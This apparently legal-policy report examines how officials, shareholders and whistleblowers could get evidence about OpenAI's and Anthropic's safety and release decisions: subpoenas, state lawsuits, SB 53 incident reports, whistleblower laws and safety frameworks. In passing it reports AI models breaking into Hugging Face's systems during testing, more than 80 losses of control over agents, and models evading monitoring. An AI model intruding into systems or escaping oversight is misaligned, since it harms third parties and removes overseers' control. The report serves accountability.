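Paragraph 18 is the most promising because it requires OpenAI to agree an agenda with the attorney general's office before each meeting and to give it "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". The attorney general could put a recent launch on the agenda and ask why the SSC had allowed it. OpenAI might answer in general terms and decline to hand over the SSC's papers, and it is debatable whether "timely information" includes them. The paragraph also names the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee rather than the SSC, so the people at the meeting may not have reviewed the model. Not For Private Gain found nothing public about how often these meetings happen or what they cover.

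The attorney general has much stronger rights when OpenAI gives a 21-day notice. The attorney general can request any information material to reviewing the notice, must receive it promptly, and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. But OpenAI has to give notice only before the Foundation consents to a change of control of the Group, a change to the Group's mission, a reduction in the Foundation's rights as a shareholder (such as its power to appoint directors), or a move of either headquarters out of California. The parties could have agreed to similar rights for the release of models above a certain risk threshold, but they did not.

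The unpublished contract between the Foundation and the Group on the SSC's approval right may be the most useful document the attorney general already has. Paragraph 9 required OpenAI to provide it promptly. If the contract defines "safety and security", the attorney general can tell whether the SSC's approval right covers an ordinary launch.

#### The missing annual report

The Group's first public report on its progress towards the mission was due around late October 2026, a year after the reorganisation. OpenAI does not seem to have published it by early November, when product launches led its *Recent news* page. Paragraph 17 sets no date for the first report, so a short delay would not clearly breach the agreement.

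So there is still no official account of how the SSC has used its powers. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in the report when the SSC had delayed releases, how it learned of safety incidents and what staff it had. Paragraph 17 requires none of this, and a report devoted mainly to the Foundation's grants might satisfy it. But even a vague report could help a claimant. If OpenAI wrote that the SSC had reviewed every major model but the minutes contradicted this, an attorney general could use them to show that the report was misleading.

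#### False information in the 2025 review

California's attorney general agreed not to object to the reorganisation on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts. The attorney general also relied on OpenAI's assertion that its information was accurate, and reserved all rights.

These terms could matter if an old release turned out to contradict what OpenAI had told the state. In paragraph 11, for example, OpenAI represented that the SSC already had the power to halt releases. If emails showed that executives had overruled the SSC in early 2025, the attorney general could argue that the representation was untrue and that the state was no longer bound by its promise not to object. But the condition covers only information that OpenAI supplied during the review, so it would not apply to a misleading answer at a quarterly meeting in 2026, though such an answer might break other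 laws.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. He subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued the Foundation and the Group. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices, Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

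California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its first page, neither of which is a charity law. One prohibits unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, roughly conduct that endangers the community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments while knowing that its safeguards were insufficient.

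Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and put growth ahead of safety, which comes close to accusing it of neglecting its mission. The suit covers models that OpenAI was running internally, and running a model internally can count as a deployment decision. But Bonta can win without proving what any director knew or why the directors acted. He probably chose these laws for that reason, rather than because he believed OpenAI had honoured its mission. He can still bring a charity claim if he finds suitable evidence.

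The complaint has already made public OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. A shareholder could cite this admission in a books-and-records demand, and it should count for much more than a newspaper's anonymous source. It would not show that any director knew about the incidents.

Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. This is one side's account, and the September subpoena was less than seven weeks old when he sued, so OpenAI may still have been collecting documents. If he is right, California filed one of the most serious cases yet against an AI developer without seeing the company's internal emails.

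The lawsuit should help, because a judge can order OpenAI to comply with discovery. The Foundation is a defendant, so the state can ask it directly for the SSC's minutes. The minutes seem relevant because Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper oversight, and the SSC is supposed to oversee the safety of model development. OpenAI might still object that a case about misleading statements has little to do with a board committee.

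### What Alabama asked for

The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) shows how much a state can request under an ordinary consumer protection law. It also concerns the July incident, and defines OpenAI to include the Foundation and board members. Its 16 requests include:

- all documents about the incident and the testing that led to it
- all materials on the unreleased model involved
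- all materials on oversight of model evaluations, including concerns that oversight was lacking
- the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and the related documents

The request for employees' names could be the most valuable to someone investigating a release, because it identifies potential witnesses and is not limited to the July incident. Alabama also asked for all staff complaints, which a shareholder could rarely get. Its requests don't mention board minutes or a decision to release a model, but they should cover minutes in which directors discussed the incident.

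OpenAI can withhold privileged documents, but it must list each one with its date, author, recipients and a brief description. In the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, such a list could have shown whether and when Jason Kwon sent Sam Altman written advice about the safety review, even if the advice itself stayed secret. Alabama also requires OpenAI to explain who destroyed any relevant document, when and why. That explanation would be useful because an OpenAI director once sent his colleagues a memo as a disappearing email.

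Officials often ask for more than they expect to get, and companies usually negotiate. If OpenAI refused to comply, Alabama would probably need a court order, and OpenAI could argue that some requests were too broad or had too little to do with Alabama consumers.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent document demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said each demand is more than 50 pages long. The FTC wants documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and plans to send demands to other AI organisations. Twelve days after sending the document demands, it demanded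 testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony relevant to possible unfair or deceptive practices. If a company refuses, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC cannot enforce a charitable purpose or a PBC's duty to balance competing interests. It could use a developer's promises about its mission only as evidence that the developer had misled consumers. For example, an internal report that a safeguard had failed would be relevant if the company had marketed that safeguard as effective.

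Consumer protection inquiries may matter more for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Anthropic has no charity above it for state officials to supervise. Such inquiries may be the main way for any official to see what Anthropic's safety staff told executives. The FTC can also share what it gathers with state law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential. In OpenAI's case, evidence the FTC collected about consumers could therefore reach an attorney general who can enforce the mission.

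### Cases about chatbot users

Other states are investigating harm to ChatGPT users. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that several of them sent OpenAI a joint subpoena about user safety in June 2026, and that the company said it would respond. The Florida Attorney General sued the Foundation and the Group that month under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices law and under common law.

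These cases may produce better evidence about releases than California's lawsuit will. California's lawsuit concerns how OpenAI tested experimental models. Florida's claims concern harm to ChatGPT users, which could happen only because OpenAI released the product, so Florida can reasonably ask for launch approvals, pre-release test results and warnings about the models that users talked to. OpenAI would have to produce whatever the judge considers relevant to those claims. It would not have to explain how its directors interpreted the mission unless that bore on whether it had deceived or harmed users.

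Other officials have focused on conflicts of interest. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists an investigation by the House Oversight Committee and a letter from ten state attorneys general asking the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stock offerings, to look into Altman's business dealings. It also describes a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo owned shares. Records of such deals could help a claimant argue that a director had a personal stake in OpenAI's rapid growth and so was not protected by section 365 of the Delaware Code, though they are not evidence about a model's safety.

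### Incident reports and audits

Some new laws require developers to create records whether or not anyone is investigating them. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

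The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, but a model that escapes its test environment without hurting anyone would normally count only if it had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Many of the 80 or more episodes that OpenAI described to Bonta may therefore have required no report. When a report is required, the developer need only give the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and does not have to say who approved the model.

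An incident report could still prove what the company knew on a particular date. If OpenAI reported that a model had evaded its monitoring, and then released a similar model a month later, it would find it hard to claim that nobody had noticed the problem. The claimant would still have to show that the directors had heard about it.

The public cannot get these reports through California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services can share them with the governor, legislators, the federal government and relevant state agencies. From 2027 it will publish only an annual summary that leaves out identifying details. A shareholder or donor would have to get a copy from the developer during a lawsuit.

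New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A report written that quickly will probably contain mistakes, but it may be franker than one that lawyers have had two weeks to revise. As in California, the reports go to officials rather than to possible claimants.

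Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). An outside auditor could check whether a developer carried out the tests in its framework, and would be a more neutral witness than the company or a former employee. The auditor's working papers might be more useful than the final report, since they should identify the documents and people the auditor consulted. If only Illinois officials receive the full findings, claimants elsewhere will have to request them in discovery. After the July incident, OpenAI itself asked California's governor to add independent audits to SB 53 (*OpenAI Report Card*), so it would be awkward for the company to dismiss an auditor's findings.

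### Why the evidence may stay private

Nobody can force an attorney general to bring a case. Before the reorganisation, a coalition's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI, sue it and have its charitable assets transferred to an independent nonprofit, and to halt the restructuring in the meantime. He negotiated the 2025 agreement instead. California allows an attorney general to authorise a private person to sue on the public's behalf, but that is also discretionary.

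Attorneys general also have to consider interests besides the mission. The agreement's opening paragraphs mention the thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits that OpenAI brings to California, and OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters there. California might therefore hesitate to accuse the company of breaching its mission, although Bonta's lawsuit suggests that he is willing to confront it.

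Officials generally keep what they collect in an investigation confidential unless they use it in court, partly for good reasons. Companies hand over documents more readily if competitors won't see them, and a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat the attack. But as a result, the attorneys general may already know a great deal about the SSC that no private claimant can use. Both spent months reviewing OpenAI's documents before October 2025, and the public has seen little beyond the terms they agreed to.

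A lawsuit would reveal more evidence, but states and companies often settle before trial. The company typically pays a penalty and promises to change its practices without admitting wrongdoing, and the documents stay private. States can, however, make publication a condition of settling. When they settled with the consulting firm McKinsey in 2021 over its work for opioid manufacturers, they required it to release thousands of internal documents. A similar condition in a settlement with OpenAI could give shareholders and donors evidence they would struggle to obtain on their own.

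## What can safety staff and whistleblowers add?

Safety staff can often tell a claimant what happened before a release, and which documents would prove it, before a court orders the company to disclose anything. Several have publicly criticised OpenAI or Anthropic since 2024. Their statements drew a lot of attention, but most would add little to a lawsuit over a particular release because they describe a company's culture rather than a specific decision. An internal memo about the decision to release the model could be much more useful, even if few people have read it.

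### What dissent can prove

Dissent is most useful when someone warned a decision-maker about a specific problem before a release. Such a warning can prove what executives or directors knew, which is usually the hardest part of the case. A general resignation statement mostly proves what the person resigning thought.

The 1986 Challenger disaster shows why it matters who received a warning. The night before the shuttle's launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F. Thiokol's managers overruled them. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the officials who decided to launch did not know about the recommendation. The warning was specific and correct, but it does not prove that those officials ignored it.

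The dissent from OpenAI's 2023 crisis was only partly useful as evidence. Ilya Sutskever's memo reached the directors but relied heavily on second-hand information. Rosie Campbell objected to a specific release, though she did not consider it very dangerous.

### The resignations

Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team that worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024, immediately after Sutskever announced he was leaving, and soon wrote that "safety culture and processes" had "taken a back seat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

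Neither man identified a model that OpenAI should have held back. Leike also complained that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. A claimant could check this by comparing OpenAI's usage records, which should exist, with its public promise to give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. But breaking that promise would not show that OpenAI released any model too early.

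Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Neither company commented immediately. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

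Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as their developers intend, agreed with Coxon and added that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. But he considered current models low-risk, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), so Anthropic would probably quote him in its defense in a dispute about an existing model. His reply could hurt the company if it later released a far more capable system and still had no plan.

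Coxon's warning mainly concerned systems that the companies may soon build, so a court might treat it like the public signs of trouble in the Citigroup case. He might say more when questioned. He was due to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October at its speaker's request, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He argued that AI developers should learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of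 models. The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it had failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI could cite that decision in its defense. Its directors' lawyers could also quote Robinson's essay, which describes his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", close to the opposite of bad faith. If Robinson is right that OpenAI is well-meaning but careless, the business judgment rule would protect most of its decisions.

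Robinson could be a much better witness than his essay suggests. He wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He may know which results the testers sent him, what executives asked him to change, and whether any test was incomplete when a report came out. A claimant's lawyer should ask him about each launch rather than about the company's culture.

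Former OpenAI employees came closer to a legal argument when they wrote to the attorneys general about the planned reorganisation because, unlike the resignation statements, their letter relied on a binding text. According to Fortune, they argued that removing the nonprofit's control over AGI would violate the duty owed to its beneficiaries and contradict its certificate of incorporation. But the letter concerned the company's structure rather than a model's release, and they were interpreting a document that anyone could read.

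### The dismissals

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The first reports said the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). A week later the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

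Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the July intrusion into Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that he believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

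OpenAI replied that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain what the researchers had shared or which rule they had broken.

Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule while doing what they believed was their job, and OpenAI may have enforced the rule more strictly because it disliked the result. To find out, a claimant would need the policies, the messages and the investigation file. METR should have its own copies of anything it received, so a claimant would not depend entirely on OpenAI for this evidence.

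Proof of retaliation would help the researchers in an employment dispute, but it would not prove that any release breached the mission. Their letter could be more useful to other claimants. In it, the researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. They wrote it after losing their jobs, but it was still an early warning about whatever OpenAI released next. If the company releases a model it can no longer monitor properly, the letter's recipients will struggle to argue that nobody had raised the problem.

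The researchers also feared that the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly. Directors who hear this have a reason to check whether warnings still reach them. Doing nothing about one letter from dismissed employees would fall well short of the bad faith that an oversight claim requires, but repeated complaints would weaken the directors' position.

Two earlier dismissals involved objections that could be better evidence. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. KFGO reported that the company accused her of sexually discriminating against a male colleague, and that she called the accusation "absolutely false". Her objection concerned a specific product and came before its planned release. If she made it in writing, the document would be useful whatever the real reason for her dismissal, although OpenAI would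 use the accusation to attack her credibility as a witness.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, said in an interview discussed in Zvi's *OpenAI #8* that he had written a memo criticising the company's security and shared it with board members before his dismissal. OpenAI reportedly fired him for leaking information, and has denied firing him for raising concerns. Because the memo apparently reached directors, it is better evidence of what the board knew than anything Leike, Coxon or Robinson published. But it was about protecting the company's secrets from theft, so it would be relevant to a release only if poor security had made that release more dangerous.

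### Disagreement can be a sign of a healthy process

A developer could reasonably argue that written objections show its safety process is working. It pays safety staff to look for problems, and some of them should disagree with a close decision. Blue Bell's directors were in legal trouble partly because their minutes recorded no discussion of food safety. If staff object to most releases, a claimant will be able to find a memo that seems to have predicted whatever goes wrong. Memos that predicted disasters that never happened will attract much less attention.

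Treating every objection as evidence of a breach could also make companies less safe, because managers would tell staff to raise problems by phone and the next reviewer would have no written record of them.

This is a good answer to a claimant who can show only that someone objected, but not to one who can also show that the company failed to deal with the objection. Suppose a tester reports that a safeguard doesn't work, and the safety team replies the next day with results from a second safeguard that does. The exchange helps the company even if the tester remains unconvinced. If nobody replies, or an executive answers only that the launch date cannot move, the same report becomes evidence against the company. A claimant should ask for the whole exchange and for records of how the company handled similar objections before other launches.

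### What insiders can lawfully disclose

No single US law protects people who report dangers at AI companies. They have to rely on several laws, which differ in whom they protect, what information they cover and who can receive the report.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or certain colleagues who can investigate |
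| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | A suspected violation of a law or regulation | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
| Federal trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual, including a contractor | Trade secrets, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal |
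| Securities rule 21F-17 | Any individual | A possible violation of securities law | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees of AI companies | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of law | Managers and federal officials |

#### SB 53

SB 53 protects a fairly small group. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who runs dangerous-capability tests should qualify, but a pre-training researcher like Coxon might not. Contractors do not qualify, although developers may use them for testing.

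SB 53's definition of danger is also narrow. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticised the law for protecting safety disclosures only if the risk meets its high threshold for a catastrophe. This criticism is fair for dangers that break no rule, but SB 53 separately protects reports that a developer has violated the law itself, which includes failing to follow its published framework. An engineer who reports that the company skipped a required test therefore does not have to show that a catastrophe was likely. Colleagues outside the group SB 53 protects could report the same violation under California's general whistleblower law.

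An employee who reports a danger that the framework doesn't cover, such as a chatbot that encourages delusions, may still have no protection under either law. Sayidali and colleagues noted that New York, unlike most states, protects employees who report more than legal violations.

The most useful part of SB 53 for a claimant may be its lesser-known rules on internal reporting. Large developers must give protected employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. At least once a quarter, the developer must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. This creates dated evidence of what the directors knew. At OpenAI, a report that reached the Group's directors should also go to Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair.

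A quarterly report could easily reach the directors after the launch. Even then, they would know about the problem when they next considered widening access to the model.

#### Trade secrets and company documents

The federal immunity lets a person give an official a document containing trade secrets without facing a trade-secret lawsuit. It does not expressly stop the employer from firing that person or suing for breach of a confidentiality agreement, so employees often need a second law, such as SB 53. It also doesn't excuse breaking into files.

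An employee takes less legal risk with a document that they saw during normal work and that bears directly on the suspected violation. If they download an entire project folder, the company can argue that they were stealing rather than reporting. Privileged documents are also risky, because the privilege belongs to the company and an employee usually cannot waive it. If a memo asks the company's lawyers for advice, the employee should consult their own lawyer before giving it to anyone else.

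#### The securities rule

Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied it to private companies as well as listed ones. The rule could cover an employee who knows that a developer told investors a model had passed tests it had failed, but not one who only thinks the release was bad for humanity. If OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, they will make many more formal statements to investors about safety, giving staff more to report.

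#### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A draft of a much broader law, the Great American AI Act, also included whistleblower protections. None of these had passed as of August, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and there has been no sign since that any has become law. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reported that Coxon's resignation had revived bipartisan support for a federal AI safety law. But unpassed bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 and Democrats take the majority, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026).

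Grassley's bill would protect whistleblowers who report dangers that are not yet illegal. Its test, a "substantial and specific" danger, has applied to federal employees for decades, and courts have not interpreted it to require a catastrophe. The version in the defence bill would also protect contractors.

The bill would prevent employers from forcing retaliation disputes into private arbitration. If the safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January sued in open court, her objections to the planned release, which would probably stay private in arbitration, might become public.

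### How OpenAI's exit agreements kept staff quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. If they refused, they risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he had nearly $2 million at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

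These agreements could keep a shareholder from getting the specific facts needed before discovery begins, because former employees are often the only people outside the company who know them. A court could still order someone who had signed to testify. A promise not to criticise also covers true statements, so an engineer who had signed could not safely tell a shareholder's lawyer that a test was missing. Even explaining why they would not talk was unsafe. When someone asked William Saunders why he had left OpenAI's safety team in early 2024, he answered "no comment", and outsiders could not tell whether an agreement prevented him from answering or he simply wanted privacy.

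After press reports about the terms, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised and said the company had never taken anyone's vested equity. Even if that is true, the threat alone could have kept people quiet.

OpenAI did not release former employees from their duty of confidentiality. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad confidentiality agreements still prevented them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for accusing OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. The criticism is fair if one treats the letter as evidence against the company, but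 the agreements stopped the signatories from giving those details.

According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. They also wanted an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts. SB 53 later gave some employees an anonymous channel inside their company, but no protection for going public.

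In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. SB 53 now bars developers from using contracts to prevent the disclosures it protects.

Pressure inside a company, as well as contracts, can keep evidence hidden. Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that the company's communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. A lack of published doubts about a model therefore does not prove that the developer's staff had none.

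### An engineer with a memo

Suppose an engineer on a California developer's testing team has a memo dated three days before a launch. The memo warned the chief executive that the team had not finished a biological weapons test required by the company's published framework. The company launched the model on time. The engineer saw the memo during normal work, and the memo has nothing to do with legal advice.

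The memo would be excellent evidence but would not prove a breach on its own. The team might have finished the test in the remaining three days. The chief executive might not have read the warning, and the directors might never have heard of it. The engineer should therefore consider both who could use the memo and who could obtain the missing records. Before deciding, they can show the memo in confidence to their own lawyer, because the federal immunity covers this if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation.

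California's attorney general is probably the best recipient for the memo. SB 53 protects the engineer because they work on testing and have good reason to suspect that the company broke the law by not following its framework. The federal immunity covers any trade secrets in the memo. The attorney general can then subpoena the test logs, the chief executive's reply and the board papers. If the developer is OpenAI, the attorney general can also investigate whether the Foundation's directors neglected its charitable purpose. Delaware's attorney general could investigate the directors too, and the federal immunity would apply, but SB 53 does not list other states' officials among its recipients. The main disadvantage of going to an attorney general is that they might do nothing, or settle without publishing the memo.

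A shareholder's lawyer would have a stronger incentive to act. The memo could supply the credible basis for a books-and-records demand. It would also let the lawyer ask for a particular document by date and recipient, which would help show a compelling need for records outside Delaware's closed list. But SB 53 does not protect disclosures to shareholders. The federal immunity covers confidential disclosures to "an attorney" and does not specify whose, so the engineer could argue that it applies. The company would reply that the lawyer wanted damages rather than to report a violation, and that breaching a duty to shareholders is not the sort of violation Congress meant. The engineer could also be sued for breach of contract. Few engineers should take that risk when they could report to the attorney general and testify later if the shareholder's lawyer subpoenas them.

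A journalist could make the problem public within days, and a company can change course quickly under that pressure, as OpenAI did after the 2024 reporting on its exit agreements. A detailed enough article might also give shareholders a credible basis to inspect records. But neither SB 53 nor the federal immunity covers disclosures to the press, so the company could fire the engineer and sue them for revealing confidential information. Staying anonymous would reduce the danger, though perhaps not by much if only six people received the memo. It would also make the memo harder to use, because someone has to confirm that it is genuine and explain what the missing test was for.

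The three researchers OpenAI fired in October were similarly exposed. Even though OpenAI had hired METR to investigate, SB 53 and the federal immunity would probably not have protected what the researchers shared with METR, because it is neither a government agency nor a law firm. An engineer who wants to share the memo with an outside evaluator should first get the company's written permission.

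## What can a developer's own test results show?

The engineer's memo would be much easier to assess alongside the developer's own test records. These can show whether a model reached a level that called for extra safeguards, and whether those safeguards were working when the company released the model. They are weaker evidence that anyone knowingly broke a rule, because almost every important result requires interpretation.

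### Four records to put in date order

A claimant should compare the threshold in the safety framework, the test result, the safeguards in place at the time, and the approval, paying as much attention to their dates as to their contents. Suppose a model crosses a threshold on Monday, an executive approves its release on Wednesday, and the required safeguard starts working on Friday. No single record looks alarming, but together they suggest that the company released the model without a safeguard it had promised.

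OpenAI should have documents for each step. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers compile their results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. If the model needs safeguards, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how well each one works and how much risk remains. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. The public gets a system card, which OpenAI can redact or summarise.

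| Record | What the public usually sees | What usually stays inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The framework's text and date | Drafts, advice on what the wording means |
| Test result | Summary scores, descriptions of the tests | Raw results, discarded runs, the Capabilities Report |
| Safeguards | A description and some test scores | The full Safeguards Report, reviewers' comments, lists of unfixed faults |
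| Approval | A statement that the safeguards were sufficient | The reasoning, any exceptions granted, who approved the release and when |

OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation. A claimant may therefore find useful witnesses outside the testing team.

System cards have become more important under SB 53, which requires large developers to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says a system card containing this information is enough. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that developers can redact what they publish but must justify the redactions. Developers can also edit a card later, so a claimant should save a copy on the day of the launch. OpenAI (2026), for example, changed the card for its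 Astra model at least twice in the month of the model's release, although it dated the changes.

A claimant can learn a lot from public dates, as the case of OpenAI's Astra model shows. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September, the company concluded that it had. Two days later, it released the model with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

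Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not added a Critical standard to the framework when it designated Astra as Critical, and called the model's protections improvised. OpenAI could reply that it had set the standard internally, and that it had written only that it expected to update the framework first. A dated internal document recording the standard would largely settle this.

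### OpenAI's two frameworks

The Preparedness Framework is the more demanding of OpenAI's two frameworks, but the legal penalties apply to the *Frontier Governance Framework* because it is the official one under SB 53.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | April 2025, with no revision by early September 2026 | May 2026 |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |
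| Models used inside OpenAI | Covers major new agents, and requires some safeguards for internal use | Covers them only in some cases |
| At the highest risk level | Development stops until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No automatic stop |
| Outside testers | OpenAI will use them for deeper tests if they are available | OpenAI "may" consult them |
| SB 53 penalty for a breach | Apparently not | Yes |

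In February 2026 OpenAI promised to clarify its Preparedness Framework, and in August it announced that it would update it to reflect new safeguards. A claimant would have to check which version of the framework was in force on the day of a release. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% to the computing power they need.

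Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework watered down, which is a fair description of its safeguards but not of its whole scope. The newer framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, and it has its own risk categories for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The Frontier Governance Framework's looser wording still makes a penalty harder to win. Under the Preparedness Framework, a claimant can ask whether OpenAI had a particular type of safeguard. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, California's attorney general would often have to argue that OpenAI's measures were not "appropriate" or that the remaining risk was not acceptable, which OpenAI's experts would dispute.

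But the newer framework also contains an easily checked promise. OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. The attorney general could ask for the document. If OpenAI had released a model without writing one, it would have violated its official framework, even if the model was safe.

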